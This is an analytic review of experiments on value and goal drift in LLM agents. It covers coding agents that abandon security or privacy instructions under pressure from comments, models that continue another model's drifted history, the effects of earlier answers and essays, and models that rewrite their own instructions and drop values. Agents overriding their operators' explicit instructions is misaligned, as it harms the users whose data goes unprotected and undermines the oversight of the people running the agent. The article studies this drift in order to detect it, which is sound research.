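| Efficiency | Security | Violations rose from 0% to 100% by step 9 | Barely drifted | Barely drifted |
| Convenience | Security | Violations rose over time | Violations rose over time | Little deliberate drift |
| Utility | Privacy | Almost always violated the instruction in the end | Drifted substantially | No deliberate drift |
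| Privacy | Utility | Almost no violations | Almost no violations | Drifted deliberately |
| Security | Convenience or efficiency | Little drift | Little drift | Little drift |

GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 abandoned instructions that went against security or privacy much more readily than instructions that protected them. Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents drift more when an instruction opposes a value they hold strongly. Grok Code Fast 1 was the exception on privacy. In one case it acknowledged the rule about anonymising records, then overrode it because of a comment that full records would help train other models.

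The researchers counted violations by searching the code for fixed patterns, and used another language model to judge whether each violation was deliberate. Even without hostile comments, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke the convenience instruction more often as the task went on. The judge model did not classify these violations as deliberate, so the agents may have just failed to carry out the instruction. In the efficiency condition, one Grok run broke the instruction at every step, so its violations were not drift.

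### Pressure and past choices build up together

GPT-5 mini's rise from 0% to 100% is consistent with compounding, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the agent's earlier choices from that of repeated comments arguing for security. By step 9, the agent had made eight choices and encountered nine rounds of these comments. Saebo and colleagues acknowledge that they did little causal analysis.

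The early steps are evidence against the simplest form of compounding. In all ten runs, the agent began by following the efficiency instruction over security. If that choice had weakened security and nothing else had mattered, the agent would have kept favoring efficiency. Instead, it favored security in every conflict by step 9, most likely because the comments influenced it more than its earlier choices did.

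Once a run had switched to security, its new choices might have made further violations more likely. The averages can't show whether this happened, because ten runs that each switched suddenly at a different step could produce the same rising curve as ten runs in which violations gradually became more frequent.

The runs without comments are a partial control, because the instruction still conflicted with the agent's trained values at each step. When told to favour utility, GPT-5 mini almost never protected privacy in these runs, so repeating the conflict was not enough to cause drift. But these runs can't show whether privacy was getting weaker. As with the adviser, testing for that would take a few cases where the losing value matters much more, such as cases involving medical records.

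Some comments also gave the agent a plausible reason to change course. One was a notice that auditors had found a critical problem and that everyone must anonymise user data immediately. An agent that believed the notice might reasonably conclude that its employer had changed the policy. It would then be following the notice because it had changed its mind about what the employer wanted, and it could still give utility the same weight as before.

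A better test would be to copy the conversation at step 8 and edit the copies. One copy could keep the comments but replace the agent's earlier code with code that made the opposite choices. Another could keep the agent's code but remove the comments. If only the first edit changed the agent's next choice, its past choices would be the more likely cause.

### Taking over another agent's history

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this test. In its experiment, agents ran a fictional hedge fund with instructions to maximise profit, while outside messages urged them to invest in low-emission companies. An older model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted towards low emissions, but the newer models barely drifted over 30 steps.

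The researchers then gave the newer models the history of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had them continue it for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash now drifted too, and generally moved further from the profit goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to that goal. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it.

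The same models had resisted similar pressure for 30 steps on their own, so pressure alone can't explain the difference. Something in the inherited history mattered, even though the new models had not made the choices it recorded. This looks more like continuing a pattern than like a value weakening because it was repeatedly overridden. But the inherited history also included messages the simulation sent to praise agents once they drifted, and all the new models continued from the same GPT-4o-mini run.

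The new models inherited investments as well. Menon and colleagues measure drift as

0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget

If the whole budget is invested, the drift score is the share held in stocks that don't fit the agent's goal. Suppose an agent told to maximise profit inherits $80 million in low-emission stocks and $20 million in profitable ones. Its drift score is 0.8. If it puts the next $100 million entirely into profitable stocks, the score is still 0.4, although every new choice has followed the goal.

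Something like this happened in a longer version, where GPT-4o-mini had to pursue low emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. Newer models took over from it ten steps after the switch was due. Most put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the old ones, and only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a score of zero within ten steps. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions explicitly covered money already invested. The result shows path dependence, but not that the models cared less about profit. In a related test, GPT-5 mini also struggled when the instructions didn't mention money already invested, and did well when they did.

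In another experiment, each model built up its own history by maximising profit for 15 steps. The researchers then rewrote its original instructions to call for low emissions, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and Sonnet 4.5 was much better at switching when it reasoned first.

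The models in this experiment had chosen profit over low emissions for 15 steps, so compounding would predict that they'd continue to prefer profit. But the models that failed to switch may not have noticed the new instructions. The researchers also didn't test them with a matching history from another model, so we can't tell whether making the earlier choices themselves mattered.

A general tendency to obey also doesn't explain which models drifted. When the system instructions and a user's message gave opposite goals, Qwen3-235B followed the system instructions more often than any other model except GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini, yet it readily adopted GPT-4o-mini's drift.

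The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first despite messages and patient deaths that gave them reason to prioritise the sickest. When models took over a history in which the agent had already drifted, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably in the main test. Menon and colleagues suspect that the simpler task made recovery easier. An agent can also re-sort a queue at any step, whereas its earlier investments stay in a portfolio until it sells them.

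### Whether models favour their own answers

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested whether seeing an earlier choice makes a model stick to it. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, then gave it advice supposedly from another model and asked again. They let the model see its first answer in some trials and replaced that answer with "xx" in others.

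| Whose answer the model was told it was | Changed when the answer was visible | Changed when it was hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Another model's | 33.2% | 31.3% |

Gemma kept a visible answer much more often than a hidden one, but only when the answer was presented as its own. When the advice was blank, it never changed an answer it could see. GPT-4o and o1-preview also favoured their visible answers.

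In a test with easy questions about even numbers, the researchers showed Gemma a wrong answer as if it were its own, and Gemma changed that answer 74.5% of the time. This suggests that the model was rereading the question while giving extra weight to its earlier answer, rather than just copying it.

The result may be consistent with inherited drift, even though Qwen3-235B and Gemini followed a history that another model had written. Menon and colleagues inserted that history into the conversation, which may have made it look like the new model's own work.

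These questions had right answers, and each trial asked the same question twice. But for losses to compound, a blunt verdict on one poem would have to affect the verdict on the next. Kumaran and colleagues also found an opposing tendency. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, contrary advice changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have. An assistant with both tendencies might keep giving blunt verdicts while clients stay silent, but become gentle after a single complaint.

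Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, asked pairs of models to assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum. The models gave their verdicts at the same time, then read each other's explanations and could revise. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash initially disagreed on about 464 disputes. Gemini changed its verdict in about 412 of them and GPT-4.1 in six.

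When the models answered in turn, however, GPT-4.1 tended to conform to verdicts it had already read. It may therefore become hard to influence only after it has given its own verdict. But the researchers never hid a model's own first verdict from it, so GPT-4.1 might have repeated its verdict even without seeing it. The models were also reconsidering one dispute, not applying their values to a new one.

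### Attitudes after writing an essay

Arguing for a position can change a person's attitude to it, especially if they feel they chose to argue for it. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tested GPT-4o for the same effect. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or an unrelated essay about statistics, and then rated him as a leader. The researchers told it to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge, but its ratings still moved towards the position it had just argued.

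A second study used 900 conversations. In half of them, the researchers told GPT-4o which essay to write. In the other half, they said it was free to choose but that one kind would be more useful to them. The table gives the change in ratings compared with the unrelated essay, in standard deviations.

| Essay | Told what to write | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.95 | +1.24 |
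| Against Putin | −0.81 | −1.09 |

The supposed choice made the shifts about a third larger, and differences in essay quality did not explain this. Lehr and colleagues argue that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human sense of self, though they don't claim it is conscious. But about three quarters of each shift occurred even without a choice, and they accept that much of this could be a "context window effect", in which favourable text makes further favourable text more likely.

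In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins and colleagues reject the comparison with human psychology. They point out that apparently irrelevant details in a prompt can change a model's replies drastically, so the wording about choice could matter even if the model has nothing resembling a self. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues answer this criticism with new data and maintain that the model mimics human dissonance.

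Whichever side is right, the size of the choice effect could depend on the exact wording, the topic or the model. Independent replications that varied all three would help. The experiment also differs from a series of value conflicts, because GPT-4o wrote only one essay before giving its ratings in the same conversation. It doesn't show whether a second essay would shift the ratings further, or whether writing about one politician would affect how the model weighed its values elsewhere.

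### Models that rewrite their own instructions

A shift could outlast a conversation if the model writes it into the instructions for its next version. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models the tools to do this and recorded 54 runs. Each model began with an empty set of instructions, drafted a version, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and either adopted it or stopped. Depending on the run, the researchers asked it to become better or happier, or gave it no goal.

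Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model and were already present in the first version. Helpfulness narrowly missed that standard. Later versions most often added adaptability, safety and care. No model adopted deception, manipulation or the pursuit of power as a value.

In 22 of the 54 runs, a new version also dropped all the words associated with a value (honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty). Six runs stopped after the first version and couldn't have dropped anything, so the rate among the rest is 22 out of 48. A value counted as dropped even if it returned later, so fewer than 22 runs may have lost one permanently.

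The two Claude models tended to drop values by shortening their instructions. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its instructions from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The final version no longer mentioned helpfulness or uncertainty. This resembles the adviser's decision to stop phoning clients for the sake of a simpler theory. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro instead replaced old terms with new ones at a fairly constant rate, so their losses did not accelerate.

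A missing word doesn't mean that the model behaves differently. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101 versions, then compared answers written before and after 20 changes spread across the run. GPT-4o, as the judge, did not reliably prefer either answer in any comparison. Even with new instructions, a model keeps the values it learned in training. For all five models Stroganov could check, the final instructions were closer to the values that model expressed without instructions than to those of the other models. Training may therefore limit drift in the same way as the original balls, which always stay in Page's urn.

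None of these runs forced a model to sacrifice one value for another. They show that a model can edit a value out of its instructions, but not that it is more likely to do so after that value has lost conflicts.

### Newer models and deployed agents

The experiments above provide very little evidence about current models or real use. They all tested models released by the end of 2025, and they used test questions or artificial tasks rather than following an agent doing ordinary work for real users. Newer models may behave quite differently, just as most of the models Menon and colleagues tested resisted pressure that had made GPT-4o-mini drift.

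The simulated tasks also lasted no more than about 50 steps, whereas *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* concerns agents that act over hundreds or thousands. If the effects of past choices add up and the agent keeps reading its full history, an effect too small to notice after 50 steps could be large after 1,000. Running many short tasks would not reveal this buildup.

Developers could look for this erosion in the records of real tasks. They could take a value conflict from late in a long task and give it to a fresh copy of the model, with the facts it needs but without the earlier choices. If fresh copies regularly favoured a value that the original agent had overridden, something in the accumulated text had probably lowered that value's weight. Developers could then restore only the agent's past choices, and then only the arguments it had read, to help identify which was responsible.
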